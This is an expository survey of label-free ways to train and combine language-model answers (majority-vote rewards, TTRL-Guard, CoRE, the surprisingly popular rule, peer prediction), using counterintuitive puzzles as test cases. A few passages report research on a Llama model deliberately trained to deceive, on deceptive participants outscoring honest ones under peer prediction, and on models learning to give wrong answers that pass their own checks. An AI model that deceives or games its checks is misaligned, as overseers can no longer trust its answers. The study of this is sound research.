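Lin and colleagues propose a fix called TTRL-Guard. It uses the flip rate, which is how often a problem's most common answer has changed in recent steps. Measuring this requires no labels. While the flip rate is high, the method reduces the reward for matching the majority and gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes. If a contested problem later settles on one answer, the method skips most further updates on it.

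Averaged over four sets of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B reached 45.5 percent accuracy with TTRL-Guard, compared with 42.3 percent with ordinary majority-vote training. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 59.7 and 57.6 percent. With Llama on MATH-500, TTRL-Guard reduced the share of problems on which performance got worse, including milder declines, from 60.2 to 28.0 percent. The method works best on problems that a model initially solves 30 to 70 percent of the time.

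The bat-and-ball problem falls just outside that range if the model answers as people do. The correct answer's 28 percent share would be enough to earn the small reward, but the method would probably never give it, because with 64 votes and a true split of 68 to 28, the leading answer would hardly ever change and the flip rate would stay near zero. TTRL-Guard protects a correct answer that is still competing for the lead, so it may not help when a strong intuition keeps the wrong answer ahead in almost every vote.

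Another fix withholds the reward when agreement is weak. *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) requires the leading answer to have at least 37.5 percent of the votes and to lead the next one by more than 12.5 percentage points. This and related changes raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five sets of questions from 41.6 to 49.3 percent, with most of the gain coming from one set. But a wrong answer of 10 cents with 68 percent of the votes would pass both tests.

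CoRE, the method of Mehrish and Vascon, can in principle overturn a strong majority. It links responses that give the same answer, and makes a link stronger when the two responses reason in similar words and the model was confident while writing them. It then looks for the group of responses that support one another most. In a simple case where all the links within a group are equally strong, a correct group of n responses beats a larger wrong group of m responses only if:

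strength of correct links > (m − 1)/(n − 1) × strength of wrong links

Each response has links to all the others in its group, so a larger group starts with an advantage. For 32 responses to the bat and ball problem, the volunteers' split would give about 22 votes for 10 cents and 9 for 5 cents. Each 10-cent response would then have 21 links and each 5-cent response 8, so the links between correct responses would have to be about 2.6 times as strong to make up the difference. Similar wording is unlikely to make them that much stronger, because responses that subtract $1.00 from $1.10 and stop should resemble one another at least as much as responses that set up an equation, which can be done in several ways.

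The difference must therefore come from confidence. Mehrish and Vascon found that neither confidence nor similarity helped much alone, but combining them did. Across 42 pairings of a model with a problem set, CoRE improved accuracy by an average of 21.7 points, compared with 20.4 for ordinary majority-vote training. They warn that CoRE can fail when a model is systematically overconfident in its wrong answers.

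### Confidence follows popularity

The psychologist Asher Koriat found that people's confidence in an answer follows how many others choose it more closely than whether it is correct, which he called the consensuality principle. People who choose the popular answer are more confident than those who don't, even when the popular answer is wrong. Weighting votes by confidence should therefore help on ordinary questions but hurt on counterintuitive ones. Frederick's respondents fit this pattern, since those who answered 10 cents thought the problem was easier than those who solved it did.

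Language models show a similar tendency. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, asked five open models for an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100. The scores followed agreement among the answers about as closely as they followed accuracy, and weighting votes by the scores gave no consistent benefit. This result does not directly apply to CoRE, which measures confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to its own text. But those probabilities could also be high for a quick subtraction, because it is easy to write and predict.

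### How often models make the same mistake

Polling several models can correct for one model's habitual mistakes only if the models' mistakes are at least partly independent. Suppose each of 25 models is right 60 percent of the time. If each has a 60 percent chance of answering any question correctly, independently of the others, the majority is right about 85 percent of the time. But if they all solve the same 60 percent of the questions and make the same mistake on the rest, the majority is right 60 percent of the time, no more often than a single model.

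Real models share more errors than chance would produce, but not all of them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. In a second collection, with 349 models and usually more options per question, they matched 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent for random choices. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

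The comparison with random choice may make the models look more alike than they are. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, and two strangers would also tend to pick the more plausible one. For counterintuitive problems, though, the cause of the agreement hardly matters, because if the question leads every model to the same wrong answer, a vote fails just as it would if the models had copied from one another.

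Denisov-Blanch and colleagues measured how concentrated wrong answers are on problems without answer options. They took 200 samples per problem on 128 problems from MATH and 128 from AIME, and examined cases where the most common answer was wrong. On MATH, that answer made up 65 to 87 percent of wrong responses, depending on the model. On the harder AIME problems, it made up 20 to 63 percent, which fits the scattered answers that Zuo and colleagues found on AIME.

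People's errors on the reflection questions are about as concentrated as the errors on MATH. Excluding blank responses, the intuitive answer made up 77 percent of the wrong answers that Stieger and Reips's volunteers gave to the widget question, 81 percent for the lily pads and 97 percent for the bat and ball. However, the MATH figures cover only problems where the vote failed, which are more likely to have one dominant mistake, so they do not describe MATH problems in general.

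The same researchers tested voting directly. They took 25 samples from each of the five models on yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense, future events and expert subjects, then counted each model's votes separately and all 125 together. No way of combining the votes consistently beat a single answer. On one set of factual questions, for example, voting raised one model's accuracy from 74.0 to 79.9 percent but left another's at 69.9 percent. Changing how random the sampling was made little difference, and altered the most common answer in only 2.9 percent of cases.

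The results most like those on counterintuitive problems came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions screened to exclude those that leading models could already answer. The five models answered between 10 and 28 percent of its yes-or-no questions correctly, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing. With voting, three of the five did slightly worse and two slightly better. The test had only 35 such questions, so these changes are too small to mean much, but the models' initial accuracy was below 50 percent, as Condorcet's reverse case requires.

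Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether models agree only because they share knowledge. They gave models 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D, although no choice was correct. Some pairs of models still agreed more than chance would predict, with correlations as high as 0.35. The measure accounts for a general preference for one letter, so the models must have reacted to the strings in similar ways. They may, for instance, have picked a letter that appeared in the string. The experiment shows that models can agree even when no answer is correct, but choosing a letter in response to a random string is very different from solving a problem.

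Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that voting cannot replace a check against the truth. They also argue that voting works in mathematics because a separate check can filter out the wrong answers, but this goes too far, since Zuo and colleagues greatly improved their models' accuracy on mathematics by training on votes alone.

Recent models have not solved the problem of shared errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models that judge which of two replies is better. They estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth with the formula:

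n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Errors from ten open models and prompts had a correlation of 0.21, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. With the same correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91 to 93 percent, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Although they come from different companies, all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

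### When written reasoning could change the majority

Chain of thought changes how often a model reaches each answer, so it can change which answer wins. Suppose a share r of a model's attempts at the bat and ball set up the equation, and a share s of those solve it correctly. The rest of the equations go wrong in different ways, and every attempt without an equation ends in 10 cents. The correct answer then wins the vote if:

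r × s > 1 − r, or r > 1/(1 + s)

If the model solves 80 percent of the equations it sets up, it has to set one up in more than 56 percent of its attempts for the correct answer to get more votes than the intuitive wrong answer. If it solves only half, the threshold rises to 67 percent. An algebra mistake takes one vote from the correct answer, but an attempt that skips the algebra also adds one to the intuitive wrong answer. A prompt that makes the model calculate can therefore help even if the model calculates badly.

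In tests by Hagendorff and colleagues, telling GPT-3-davinci-003 to use algebra cut its intuitive answers until they were only slightly more common than its correct ones. This result is an average over many problems rather than over repeated attempts at one, so it doesn't show how a vote on any single problem would have gone. A model might solve some problems every time and fail others every time, in which case voting would change nothing.

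Written reasoning may help less with Bertrand's box than with the bat and ball. The intuitive answer to the bat and ball comes from skipping a step, but the intuitive answer to Bertrand's box rests on an argument, so a model can write out that argument in full and still answer 1/2. More attempts would repeat the same argument. Asking the model to imagine opening a drawer in each of 300 boxes, as Bertrand suggested, would be more likely to change the majority answer than a general instruction to think step by step.

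A model can also use its reasoning to check an answer instead of voting on it. He and colleagues tested this on a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a solution takes some searching, but checking one takes only a little arithmetic. They rewarded two small models according to the models' own checks, and both became more accurate than when they were rewarded for confidence. The checks became less reliable early in training, as the models learned to produce wrong answers that passed, but later recovered.

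Checking the answer to the bat and ball problem would reveal the error even if every sample agreed on 10 cents, because the two prices would not add up to the stated total. Checking a proposed probability for Bertrand's box is harder, because a model has to count the cases correctly or simulate the draws, which is most of the work of solving the problem.

Voting adds little to the label-free methods that prompt a base model for a one-word verdict. If the model assigns "true" a probability of 70 percent after the 10-cent claim, about 70 percent of its samples will be "true", and the majority will match the label that already had the higher probability. A vote can improve on that label only if the model reasons before it answers, so that its attempts can reach different conclusions.

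## Whether predicting the common error reveals the correct answer

People who answer 5 cents to the bat-and-ball problem often know that many others will answer 10 cents. A majority vote does not use that knowledge, but Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a rule that does. Each respondent answers the question and forecasts how many of the others will give each answer. The rule selects the answer that is more common than the respondents forecast on average, even if most of them chose a different one. Prelec and colleagues call this the surprisingly popular answer.

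The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Those who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree, and those who say no also expect most people to say yes. The average forecast for "yes" is therefore higher than the actual share, so the rule picks "no". When the question was whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, "yes" got more votes than people had forecast, so the rule picked "yes", which was the majority's answer and correct.

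### The assumptions and the proof

The proof applies to ideal respondents and a question with two possible answers. In one possible world Philadelphia is the capital, and in another it isn't. The respondents share background knowledge and know how the vote would split in each world, but they don't know which world they are in. Each has private evidence that is independent of everyone else's within each world, and votes for the answer that seems more probable. There must also be enough respondents that chance doesn't affect how the vote splits.

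The argument has two steps:

1. The correct answer gets more votes than it would get if it were wrong. People vote for an answer when their evidence favours it, and such evidence is more common when the answer is true.
2. Respondents who are unsure which world they are in forecast a share somewhere between the two possible shares. The average forecast for the correct answer is therefore lower than its actual share.

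In a model of the Philadelphia question, Prelec and colleagues suppose that 20/21 of people would vote "yes" if it were the capital and 2/3 vote "yes" when it isn't. Someone who votes "yes" is 2/3 confident, and so forecasts a "yes" share of:

2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 6/7

Those who vote "no" forecast 5/7. The average forecast is about 81 percent, well above the actual 67 percent, so "no" is surprisingly popular.

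A second model, for the Columbia question, has exactly the same votes and confidence but a different correct answer:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "yes" voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "no" voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average forecast for "yes" | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

No method that uses only votes and confidence could get both questions right, because it would have to treat them identically. Real people tend to be more confident in popular answers. Koriat (2017) notes in *Can People Identify “Deceptive” or “Misleading” Items that Tend to Produce Mostly Wrong Answers?* that discussing a misleading question in a group makes the error more common.

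The rule still works when forecasts are less than ideal, for example when people simply forecast the vote in the world they think more likely. But if they have no idea what others think and forecast an even split, the rule gives the same answer as a majority vote. The economist Aurelien Baillon points out this weakness in an article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences.

### Bertrand's box and the bat and ball

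Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 percent of people give the correct answer to Bertrand's box, 2/3, and expect 25 percent of people to do so. The other 70 percent answer 1/2 and expect only 10 percent to answer 2/3. The average forecast for 2/3 is:

0.30 × 25% + 0.70 × 10% = 14.5%

The actual share is 30 percent, so the rule picks 2/3, although a majority vote would pick 1/2.

The correct answer doesn't need anything like 30 percent. If a share *s* of people give it, those people forecast *c* for it and everyone else forecasts *w*, the rule picks it when:

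*s* > *w*/(1 − *c* + *w*)

With the forecasts above, the threshold is about 12 percent. But only 6 percent of Bar-Hillel and Falk's students solved the card version of the problem. The rule would have worked on their answers only if the students who were wrong had expected fewer than about 5 percent to answer 2/3.

For the bat-and-ball problem, we can replace the invented forecasts with the guesses of Frederick's respondents. Those who answered 10 cents expected 92 percent of people to be right, presumably by giving the same answer, which leaves at most 8 percent for 5 cents. Those who answered 5 cents expected 62 percent to agree with them. These forecasts put the threshold at about 17 percent. Among Stieger and Reips's volunteers who gave one of the two answers, 29 percent answered 5 cents. If their forecasts resembled those of Frederick's respondents, the average forecast for 5 cents would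 have been 24 percent, and the rule would have picked the correct answer by a small margin.

The people who answered 5 cents overestimated how many others would give the same answer, an error ideal respondents would not make. The rule succeeds here because the predictions of those who answered 10 cents were even less accurate, since they hardly considered that anyone might answer differently.

### Whether people who solve a problem know the usual mistake

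Counterintuitive problems look well suited to the rule because solving one often involves noticing and rejecting the tempting answer. In seven studies reported in *The Metacognitive Advantage of Deliberative Thinkers*, Mata, Ferreira and Sherman (2013) found that people who reasoned carefully tended to know both the correct answer and the intuitive one. In the first study, 62 to 86 percent of those who solved a problem guessed that most others had given the intuitive answer. Of those who got it wrong, at least 96 percent expected most others to agree with them.

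Šćeta, Sliško and Erceg (2022), in *Predicting the Most Common Incorrect Response*, gave the Cognitive Reflection Test to 169 students in Sarajevo. An hour later, 94 of them tried to pick the most common wrong answer to each question from four options. Students who had solved more questions did better at this (a correlation of 0.47), but the wording of the task favoured them. Someone who believes the ball costs 10 cents can't sensibly choose 10 cents as the most common *wrong* answer, whatever they expect others to say. Mata and colleagues asked what most others answered, which is closer to the forecast the rule needs.

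### Tests on people

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items. Three groups of 32 to 51 people, mostly students, judged whether the largest city in each US state was its capital. Another 39 people, recruited online, answered 80 true-or-false trivia questions. Twenty-five dermatologists judged whether photographed skin lesions were malignant. Twenty art professionals and 20 graduate students estimated the prices of 90 artworks.

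Overall, the rule made 21.3 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. On the questions for which the researchers also recorded confidence, it made 24.2 percent fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence. The reduction was largest for state capitals, at 48 percent, because anyone who knows the capital can easily see that a more famous city will mislead others. It was only 14 percent for the trivia questions, where most of the average forecasts were between 40 and 60 percent, which left the rule few chances to overturn a majority.

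The art prices show how a minority answer can win. Both groups tended to guess low because expensive works are rare. A majority of the professionals would recognise that a $100,000 work cost more than $30,000 only about 10 percent of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50 to about 25 percent.

None of these questions required a calculation. Kong, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without a Prior*, tested a related method on problems that did, including Monty Hall. Each person gave an answer and named one or more answers that others might give, rather than forecasting percentages. The method assumes that people who have found a better answer can often name worse ones, but not the reverse. It ranks the answers so that, as far as possible, each person's own answer is above the others they named.

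With only two answers, the method compares two counts. If 24 of the people who answer 2/3 to Bertrand's box name 1/2, and 7 of those who answer 1/2 name 2/3, then 2/3 ranks first. The size of each group affects the ranking only through these counts. With more answers, the method squares the counts and chooses the ranking with the largest total of squared counts for people who name an answer ranked below their own.

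In one problem, the task is to find how many times a small circle turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle with three times its radius. The small circle turns four times because its centre travels around a circle with four times its radius. The intuitive answer is three, the ratio of the two circumferences. Three received 134 votes and four received 16, but the method ranked four first.

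It also ranked the correct answer first for Monty Hall and for a problem about a witness to a taxi accident, which has the same structure as the fruit market. In the taxi problem, 15 percent of taxis are blue and a witness who is right 80 percent of the time says the taxi was blue, so the probability that it was blue is about 41 percent. The most popular answer was 80 percent, as the people who answered 41 percent had predicted.

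On all 35 mathematics problems, the method's top answer was correct 29 times and the most popular answer 24 times. The net gain of five is encouraging but small, and most respondents were highly educated. Still, these problems provide more direct evidence than the state capitals do, because several have a well-known intuitive error.

### Tests on language models

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular rule on yes-or-no questions. They asked models for answers and, in separate prompts, for the percentage of language models that would answer "yes". The rule did not consistently improve on a majority vote. On factual questions, its accuracy was within about two percentage points of the majority vote's for each of the five models. On Humanity's Last Exam, the largest change was a gain of about five points for one model, or roughly two of the 35 questions.

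They also tried reversing the rule, so that it picked the answer with *less* support than forecast. On Humanity's Last Exam, the reversed rule was right 80 percent of the time. They conclude that the rule's signal pointed away from the truth on these questions. (An appendix to the paper states that the rule brought large gains there, but the results show otherwise.)

The 80 percent is less striking than it looks because the models answered most of these questions wrongly, so reversing almost anything that followed their votes would have scored well. Reversing each model's majority vote would have been right on 71 to 91 percent of the questions, depending on the model. To use reversal as a method, one would first have to know that the models were usually wrong. The result does show that the forecasts failed to identify a better-informed minority.

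In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion. They estimated the forecasts from how often the models agreed across a whole dataset, instead of asking the models to make them. If two models agree on 80 percent of yes-or-no questions and the first answers "yes", the forecast is an 80 percent chance that the second will too.

Ai and colleagues prove that, on average, the correct answer has a smaller lead under this version of the rule than under a majority vote. The rule subtracts the forecast from the votes, so it discounts agreement even though agreement is useful evidence when most models are usually right. In a simulation of four models that were right 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent of the time on two-option questions, the rule was 79.9 percent accurate, compared with 85.1 percent for a majority vote.

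They propose two alternatives. Inverse Surprising Popularity uses the forecasts that would have followed if each model had given a different answer. In the example, it would subtract 20 percent from the support for "yes" instead of 80, so agreement counts for more. It scored 90.5 percent in the simulation. The other method, Optimal Weight, gives a model that is right with probability *x* on questions with *K* options a weight of:

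ln((*K* − 1)*x*/(1 − *x*))

On two-option questions, a model that is right 90 percent of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one that is right 60 percent of the time gets 0.41, so one strong model can outvote five weak ones. Without the correct answers, the method estimates each model's accuracy from how often that model agrees with the others.

The gains over a majority vote were modest on real questions. Ai and colleagues had four models answer MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Optimal Weight, which gives better models more weight, was right 90.4 percent of the time, and a majority vote 89.3 percent. On the questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong answer, a majority vote was right 17.2 percent of the time, Inverse Surprising Popularity 18.7 percent and Optimal Weight 24.8 percent.

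Both alternatives assume that every model does at least as well as random guessing. If most models answered a hundred shopping problems by subtracting and stopping there, their agreement would make them look accurate, and the one model that did the algebra would look like the worst. Including ordinary questions could help if the models that do well on those also solve the puzzles.

Neither study fully tests the original idea. In the version that Ai and colleagues used, the forecast depends only on which option each model chose, not on the content of the question. It therefore can't reflect whether a model has identified a particular problem as a trap, and that information is what makes forecasts valuable on counterintuitive problems.

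### Whether one model can supply the informed minority

The rule can help only if some respondents have the correct answer, and it helps more if they expect most others to be wrong. In a group of people, these respondents know something the rest don't. Samples from one language model all come from the same network and differ only by chance.

This makes the forecasts less useful. The rule works on ideal respondents because they don't know how the vote will turn out, and their forecasts are wrong in a predictable direction. If a model could predict its own votes perfectly, there would be no gap between forecast and vote. For example, if 30 percent of its samples answered 2/3 and every sample forecast 30 percent, neither answer would be surprisingly popular. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that models predict the vote much better than they predict whether an answer is correct. Any remaining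 gap could easily be noise, since with 25 samples a share of 30 percent typically varies by about 9 points in either direction.

Chain of thought might create the missing minority. If a model checks 10 cents and rejects it, its attempt contains both the correct answer and the usual mistake, so a forecast made at the end could take the mistake into account. A model that stops at 10 cents would probably forecast near-complete agreement. If the forecasts for the correct answer were 25 percent after the first kind of attempt and 10 percent after the second, as in the invented example, the method would need about 12 percent of attempts to reach the correct answer, compared with half for a majority vote. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues could not have detected this effect because they asked for answers and forecasts separately.

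The rule can also fail when a model forecasts people's answers but the votes come from models, even though models have learned a good deal about which questions tempt people. Suppose a model correctly forecasts that 28 percent of people will answer 5 cents, but only 20 percent of its own samples give that answer. The rule would then pick 10 cents merely because the model did worse than people.

### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

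Peer prediction also uses the relationship between people's answers, but it scores each answer instead of choosing one for the whole group. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models:

1. Several models, the participants, answer a question.
2. Another model, the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer. The expert can be much weaker than the participants.
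3. The expert sees a second participant's answer and estimates the probability again.
4. The second participant's score is the logarithm of the new probability minus the logarithm of the old one.

The method repeats this for every pair of participants and averages the scores. It then trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring response to each question over the lowest-scoring one.

The main theorem assumes that all participants and experts share the same beliefs about how the answers are related. Under this assumption, honest answers are an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest, and no other equilibrium rewards participants more on average. A second theorem shows that this guarantee holds approximately when beliefs differ within limits, if there are enough participants and experts.

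In the main experiment, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to deceive, which lowered its accuracy. Training on peer prediction scores then recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. The same training had little effect on Llama models that had not been trained to deceive. So the method restored answers the model already had, and there is little sign that it produced new ones.

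The theorem can hold even when every participant is wrong, because a shared mistaken intuition is not deception. The theorem defines an honest answer as whatever the participant privately concluded, so a model that believes the answer to Bertrand's box is 1/2 is honest when it answers 1/2.

The scores could also favour the popular error. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an expert can't solve Bertrand's box and gives 1/2 and 2/3 equal probability. After seeing one participant's answer, it gives an 80 percent chance that another participant will agree. The first answer then scores ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, if the second matches it and ln(0.2/0.5), or −0.92, if the second differs. If 70 percent of participants answer 1/2, that answer scores about 0.05 on average and the correct answer, 2/3, scores about −0.50. Training on these scores would push the model towards 1/2.

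Qiu, Carroll and Allen argue that someone who gets a tricky problem right can often guess where others will go wrong, and so can help the expert predict their answers. Their method scores the full written reasoning, so a participant can include an explanation of the common mistake. Suppose a participant answers 2/3 and explains why most people say 1/2, and this raises the expert's estimate for 1/2 from 50 to 70 percent. The average score for the correct response is then about 0.08, slightly more than the popular answer earns. Explaining the mistake could therefore move the correct answer above the popular one, if the expert can use the explanation.

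They tested the method on groups in which most participants were deceptive, but not on honest mistakes that most participants share. With an expert of 7 billion parameters, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when two or three of the four participants were deceptive. With an expert of 360 million parameters, honest answers scored higher when two participants were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. Models instructed to deceive can give different wrong answers, whereas an intuition usually leads them to the same one, so an intuition could be harder to overcome.

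The scores also correlated only weakly with whether individual answers were correct, at 0.19 with an expert of half a billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. When the researchers averaged scores and accuracy within subjects, the correlation was 0.80 for mathematics but −0.56 for general knowledge. The mathematics result is encouraging, but averages could hide individual problems on which the popular wrong answer scored highest.

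## What an item needs to be a fair test

A study can show that a method chose a popular wrong answer only if everyone agrees which answer is wrong. The bat-and-ball problem meets this requirement because anyone can check the answer by adding up the two prices. Probability puzzles are riskier because the correct answer often depends on how someone learned a fact, which a short description may leave out. A model marked wrong on such a puzzle may have correctly solved a slightly different one.

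### The stolen petunias

One problem in the collection by Avena and colleagues has this weakness. A greenhouse holds 51 petunias and 50 orchids. A man steals two plants at random and hides them in a bag, but Bob sees that one of the two is a petunia. What is the probability that the man took two petunias?

The thief could have taken any of 5,050 pairs, of which 1,275 are two petunias, 1,225 are two orchids and 2,550 are one of each. If Bob glimpsed one of the two plants at random, he would see a petunia in all 1,275 cases with two petunias and in half of the mixed cases, also 1,275, so the probability of two petunias is 1/2, the published answer. But if Bob learned only that the bag held at least one petunia, all 2,550 mixed pairs remain possible, and the probability is 1,275/3,825, or 1/3.

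More generally, if Bob would notice a petunia in a mixed pair with probability *q*, the answer is 1/(1 + 2*q*). The wording suggests a glimpse of one plant, which makes *q* equal to 1/2. But petunias might be so much brighter than orchids that Bob would notice one in nearly every mixed pair, and then the answer would be close to 1/3. Avena and colleagues warn solvers not to confuse knowing that a specific plant is a petunia with knowing that at least one is, but they don't state in the problem which of these Bob knows.

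A careless solver would also give the published answer, by reasoning that the other plant must be either a petunia or an orchid. A model could therefore be marked correct without working through the problem, while a careful model that took "one of the two" to mean "at least one" would be marked wrong.

The greenhouse problem is a version of the two-child problem, which Martin Gardner published in *Scientific American* in 1959. Mr. Smith has two children, and at least one of them is a boy. What is the probability that both are boys? Gardner answered 1/3, because boy-boy, boy-girl and girl-boy are equally likely. He later accepted that the question was ambiguous. The answer is 1/3 if someone picks Mr. Smith at random from all fathers of two who have a son. It is 1/2 if someone picks a father of two at random, then picks one of his children at random, and that child is a boy. Bar-Hillel and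 Falk imagined meeting Mr. Smith on a walk with his son. If he is equally likely to take either child, the other is a boy with probability 1/2. In a culture where fathers take a son whenever they have one, the probability is 1/3.

Wording also affects which answer people find tempting. In 2004 Craig Fox and Jonathan Levav told business students that Mr. Smith had at least one boy and asked about "the other child", and 85 percent answered 1/2. When they instead said that the children were not both girls and asked whether both were boys, 39 percent answered 1/2.

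Avena and colleagues use the opposite rule in another problem. Two coins, drawn at random from a till with 3 new and 9 old coins, fall on the floor, and a passer-by says that at least one new coin is showing heads. They count every case where the remark would be true and get a probability of 10/21 that both coins show heads. If the passer-by had looked at one coin and described it, the answer would be 1/2.

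Such problems are easy to repair by saying how the information was obtained. If Bob pulls one plant out of the bag at random and it is a petunia, the answer can only be 1/2. If an inspector always checks both plants and reports only whether there are any petunias, the answer after a "yes" can only be 1/3.

### A strike with no end

Another of their problems depends on facts the solver has to supply. Buses arrive at random, on average every 10 minutes, and there is a strike on 1 percent of days. At 10 in the morning, someone has waited an hour without seeing a bus. How much longer should they expect to wait?

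On a normal day, the chance of seeing no bus for an hour is e^(−6), or about 0.25 percent. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a strike has therefore risen from 1 percent to about 80 percent. The expected wait is 10 minutes on a normal day and, in the published solution, 864.5 minutes during a strike:

0.197 × 10 + 0.803 × 864.5 ≈ 696 minutes

The 864.5 minutes consist of 840 minutes until midnight, 10 minutes for the next bus and 14.5 minutes to allow for further strikes on the following days. Avena and colleagues assume that the strike ends at midnight and that buses start running immediately, but they state neither in the problem. If the first buses ran at 6 in the morning, the answer would be about 985 minutes. It would be better to ask for the probability of a strike, because the answer, 80 percent, doesn't depend on when the strike ends.

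Avena and colleagues accept two answers to a problem about a pair of guards. Each guard claims to have tossed a coin ten times. The first reports ten heads, the second reports a mixture of heads and tails, and one of them is lying. One accepted answer is that the guards are equally likely to be lying, because every sequence of ten tosses has the same probability. The other is that the second guard is more likely to be lying, because someone who wanted to be believed would not claim ten heads. Anyone who picked at random between the first guard, the second guard and "equally likely" would be right two-thirds of the time.

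### Why Sleeping Beauty cannot serve

Experts disagree about the answers to some puzzles even when every detail is clear. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that awakening, and wake her again on Tuesday. Each time she wakes, they ask how confident she is that the coin landed heads.

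The philosopher Adam Elga argued for 1/3, and David Lewis replied that the answer is 1/2. Lewis reasoned that Beauty knew the whole plan in advance and learns nothing new when she wakes, so she has no reason to change her mind about a fair coin. A common argument for 1/3 is that only a third of awakenings follow heads. In 1,000 repetitions, the coin lands heads about 500 times, which leads to 500 awakenings, and tails about 500 times, which leads to 1,000.

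Nobody could mark a label-free method right or wrong on the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, because 1/2 and 1/3 both have respected defenders. A researcher could instead ask what share of awakenings follow heads, which everyone agrees is a third, but that question avoids the dispute about what Beauty should believe.

A simulation would not settle the Sleeping Beauty problem either, because the coin would land heads in half of the experiments, but only a third of the awakenings would follow heads. For the greenhouse problem, one program could give Bob a random glimpse and another could tell him whether there were any petunias, and both would run without errors. Marilyn vos Savant in effect ran such a check on the two-child problem by asking readers with two children, at least one of them a boy, whether both were boys. Of the 17,946 who replied, 35.9 percent had two boys. This supports an answer near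 1/3 for families chosen in that way, but it can't show that Gardner's question was about such families.

Enumeration and simulation can catch mistakes in a calculation but not a misreading of the problem. To test the wording, a researcher could give the problem, without the answer, to several people who know probability and ask each to write a simulation. If their simulations give different answers, the wording needs more work.

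### How many people give the intuitive answer

An item also needs evidence that people find its wrong answer tempting, and Avena and colleagues published none for their problems. The 150 reflection questions described earlier do have human answers, but few for each question. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023), the journal version of that study, reports that each participant saw one randomly chosen question of each kind. The 455 participants kept in the analysis therefore gave about nine answers to each reflection question. The overall figures, 38 percent correct and 55 percent intuitive, are reliable for the whole set, but for a single question, nine answers leave an uncertainty of about 17 percentage points either way.

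Weatherhead, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioural Reflection Test*, took more care over fewer questions. They tried out candidates on about 240 students and dropped those that were far too easy or hard, that failed to separate strong from weak reasoners, or that had no clear intuitive answer. Four remained:

| Question | Correct answer | Intuitive answer |
|---|---|---|
| A man buys a cow for $800, sells it for $1,000, buys it back for $1,100 and sells it for $1,300. How much does he make? | $400 | $300 |
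| A snail climbs 3 feet up a 10-foot wall each day and slides down 2 feet each night. How many days does it take to reach the top? | 8 | 10 |
| A rope ladder hangs from a ship, with its rungs 20 cm apart and the lowest touching the water. The tide rises 15 cm an hour. When will three rungs be under water? | Never | After 4 hours |
| Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? | Yes | Cannot be determined |

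The man makes $200 on each sale, but people are tempted to subtract the extra $100 he pays to get the cow back. The snail is at 7 feet after seven days and nights, so it reaches the top on the eighth day. The ladder rises with the ship. If Anne is married, she is a married person looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is a married person looking at her.

The 473 online participants solved an average of 1.44 of the four questions, or 36 percent, compared with 2.88 of four on an older test that many of them had seen before. In the researchers' role-playing study, people gave the intuitive answer to 41.1 percent of these questions, so roughly a quarter of the answers must have been wrong in some other way. The errors were much less concentrated on the intuitive answer than errors on the bat-and-ball problem.

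Weatherhead and colleagues took the four questions from online collections of trick questions, so a language model may have been trained on them many times, along with their solutions. The ladder question also depends on knowing that ships float, which it doesn't state.

Errors can easily enter a study after the questions are ready, as their scoring shows. They used lists of expected replies to sort answers into correct, intuitive and other, and three language models voted on the answers that the lists didn't settle. The first version of the procedure agreed with one of the researchers on only 86.4 percent of 125 answers that the researcher had sorted by hand. Agreement rose to 99.2 percent after they revised the procedure and corrected some mistakes in the hand sorting.

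### Controls in which the obvious answer is right

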